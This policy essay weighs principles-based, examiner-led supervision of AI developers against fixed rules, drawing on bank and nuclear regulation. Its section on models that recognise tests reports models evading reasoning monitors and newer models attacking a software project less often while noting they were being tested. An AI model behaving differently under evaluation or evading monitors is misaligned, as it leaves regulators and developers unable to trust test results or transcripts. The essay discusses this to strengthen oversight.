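The most serious objection to risk-focused examination of AI developers is that an examiner without a measure of safety may start to rate how professional a company's procedures look. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management, on its current path, will produce technical practices that suit large companies and their experts but do too little to reduce harm.

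An examiner can use altered transcripts and repeated evaluations, as at Larkmoor, to expose a weak control, even though these methods can't show how likely a disaster is.

An examiner can also compare developers. If four of them spend a month trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities and a fifth spends two days, the fifth should have to explain why. This comparison fails when every developer makes the same mistake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and regulators made many of the same mistakes.

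One advantage of fast change is that an examiner soon learns whether her forecasts were right. She could write down how well she expects a developer's next model to do on a cyberattack evaluation, then compare her forecast with the result a few months later. If her forecasts are usually too low, she and her managers will know to trust them less. This would do more to improve her judgement of what models can do than of whether safeguards will hold, but she could also forecast how many breaches a new monitoring system will catch in a trial.

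An agreed measure of risk would not solve everything. RBS, for example, lost money on assets that its statistical risk models covered. A checklist has the same problem, since someone has to choose the tests and the passing scores.

Because there is no measure, a regulator should be much more cautious about good ratings than about bad ones. An examiner can often show that a company's evidence is inadequate, but she can rarely show that its model is safe. Examining a developer less often because of its good ratings, as the FSA did with RBS, would therefore be a mistake.

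### Scarce experts and regulatory capture

Wills and Bennett both borrow from bank supervision, which has a poor reputation. After three American banks failed in 2023, virtually everyone, including the supervisory agencies, put a considerable share of the blame on supervision, according to Tarullo (2026). He warns that similar shortcomings in supervision might be more widespread. An AI regulator would be copying a model that experienced officials have often failed to make work.

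It would also need people who are hard to hire. According to Bennett, in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people. Although that is a small number for a government, it is a lot to recruit in a field where companies compete fiercely for the same people. Some experts would accept lower pay for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions, as Wills suggests, but the offshore drilling regulator could not attract enough talented inspectors.

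Another possibility is an oversight body that the industry pays for and the government supervises. FINRA, a private organisation that oversees American securities brokers, is the usual example. Thomas (2026) proposed one for AI in April, and Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have since called for something similar. Such a body could probably pay higher salaries than a government agency. But it would depend on the companies it oversees for its income, so government officials would need enough expertise of their own to notice if it became too lenient.

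Bennett concedes that supervision makes regulatory capture worse, because supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret. He repeats several remedies from Wills. Supervisors could rotate between companies at least every five years and wait several years before taking a job at one they had overseen. Teams could examine the same subject at several companies, and one member could have the job of arguing against the others' conclusions.

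Some of these remedies would make hiring harder. An AI expert who leaves the government will probably want to work for one of a few companies, some of which she would have supervised. A long ban on working for those she supervised might deter her from joining the government at all. Comparing companies on the same subject has fewer drawbacks and also gives examiners a better standard for judging each one.

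### Discretion and legal uncertainty

A developer may not know what a broad duty requires until an examiner objects. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the criteria for a good plan are too vague, inspectors may be unable to enforce them consistently, and some may use the ambiguity to favour the firm. If the criteria are too specific, firms lose the flexibility that justified the approach. A regulator can limit arbitrary decisions by requiring examiners to give written reasons and letting companies appeal, although both take time.

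Schuett and colleagues think the leading AI developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. This is reasonable for the companies they name, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but less so for a new competitor with 100 employees and no lawyers who know the regulator. Limiting the broadest duties to the largest developers would reduce this problem.

Julia Black's more fundamental criticism of principles-based regulation is that it needs trust between regulators and firms in order to work, although it can also help build that trust. Firms must believe that the regulator will not punish an honest difference of interpretation, and the regulator must believe that firms are trying to achieve the purpose of the rule. But if the regulator never punishes anyone, firms can ignore the principle.

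AI developers give a regulator little reason for that trust. Schuett and colleagues assume that the companies' incentives conflict with the public interest, yet they recommend starting with broad principles. To address this, they propose close oversight, so that regulators check what firms do instead of trusting them. Their proposal therefore depends much more on inspection than on the wording of the principles. A government that adopted the principles without hiring the examiners would get the arrangement Black warned about.

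### Leaks

A supervisor with access to a company's secrets is an attractive target for thieves. Wills lists this among the main drawbacks of supervision. Bennett suggests that officials should study a model's inner workings at the company's offices, so that the government never holds its own copy of the weights. This would remove the worst danger, although examiners would still take away notes that a rival or a foreign government might want.

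Bennett also expects supervisors to have little interest in training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. But METR used internal data on training methods in its assessment of Anthropic. Developers could more safely admit supervisors who avoided such information, but those supervisors would have trouble examining one of the main risks of fast change.

### Models that recognise a test

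Some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes direct testing less reliable. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's abilities and safety tests, described more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

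The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a related problem in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When it replayed a test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone can't show whether the newer models are safer or just behave better when they notice a test.

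A fixed government test is especially vulnerable. Bennett worries that companies will prepare for predictable checks, and a model may learn to recognise them even if nobody at the company intends it to. An examiner with discretion can vary the test, but a capable model may recognise the variations too.

An examiner can rely more on records of real work, such as the transcripts of agents that have been writing code for the company. These agents have less reason to suspect a test. But the records may not include the rare situation that worries her, and a model that can evade monitors may leave a misleading transcript. Neither method of examination solves this problem well yet. A risk-focused examiner can at least ask how the developer knows that its models behave the same way outside tests, and treat a good test result as weak evidence if the developer doesn't know.

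### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose that governments start mostly with broad principles, have regulators and independent reviewers closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build expertise. As regulators learn which practices work, they would write more specific rules.

The proposal rests on seven assumptions, most of which still look sound:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing.
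- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty.

The sixth assumption is the most doubtful. Judging a plan takes skill, as the experience with meat plants shows, and an AI examiner must do it without an agreed measure of safety. Finding a fault in someone else's plan is often easier than writing a good one, though, and a regulator can hire experts to help. Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be better if regulators turn out to be poor judges.

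Nuclear regulation in the United States moved in the opposite direction. Regulators started with specific rules and began to rely more on principles in the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear technology came from the American military, so the first regulators knew more than the industry did. AI regulators, by contrast, start out knowing less and would have to learn from the companies before they could write good detailed rules.

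### Which rules are ready now

Schuett and colleagues judge how specific a requirement should be partly by asking how well experts understand the risk and whether they know how to reduce it. In 2024 they applied these questions to nine safety practices. The table covers five of them and adds examples of requirements that a regulator could impose now.

| Practice | How specific Schuett and colleagues would make it | What a regulator could require now |
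|---|---|---|
| Reporting to government | Quite specific | Report serious incidents by a deadline, and give notice of each new model used internally |
| Receiving reports of software flaws | Relatively specific for ordinary software, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Provide a contact point and do not punish researchers who follow its rules |
| Security | Between specific and broad | Log every access to a model's weights, and require two people to approve a copy |
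| Capability evaluations | Broad | Keep full records and explain why the testing was thorough enough |
| Preventing misuse | Broad | Show that safeguards withstand serious attempts to defeat them |

Incident reporting is the clearest candidate for a fixed rule. A reporting deadline of a few days will suit next year's models as well as this year's, and several laws already set one. The definition of an incident needs more care. A definition that includes thefts, escapes from testing environments and serious monitoring failures, even when nobody is hurt, would give the regulator earlier warning.

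Basic security is also ready for compliance checking, because many of the precautions come from ordinary computing. An examiner who knows nothing about AI can check whether a company cancels employees' passwords when they leave. Schuett and colleagues would leave more room for judgement on attacks specific to AI, where the best defences are uncertain. They suggest drawing on national security experts, who know more about attacks by foreign governments than many people in the industry do.

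Coglianese and Crum also see room for a few fixed rules about how models respond. For example, a regulator could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when someone asks for help with self-harm. The developer would still have to look for dangers the rule didn't mention.

Capability evaluations are not ready for a detailed national rule. Schuett and colleagues point out that the best way to draw out an ability can differ between models, and that a developer's own staff usually know the most about how to do it. If a government prescribed one method, every company might have to use a test that underestimated its models. But the government could require developers to keep the original results, state in advance what score would cause concern, and repeat the test when better methods become available. An examiner would then have something definite to check before judging the quality of the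 work.

Examinations could show when a broader requirement is ready to become a rule. If examiners at several developers keep finding the same weakness, and the same correction keeps working, the regulator should require that correction of every developer. Otherwise, the regulator could easily put off writing rules indefinitely, since each company would prefer to negotiate its own arrangement.

Any rule that names a particular test should have an expiry date. The regulator might require developers to use a certain cyberattack evaluation for 12 months, and then have to renew or replace the requirement. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, so even a year could be too long for some tests.
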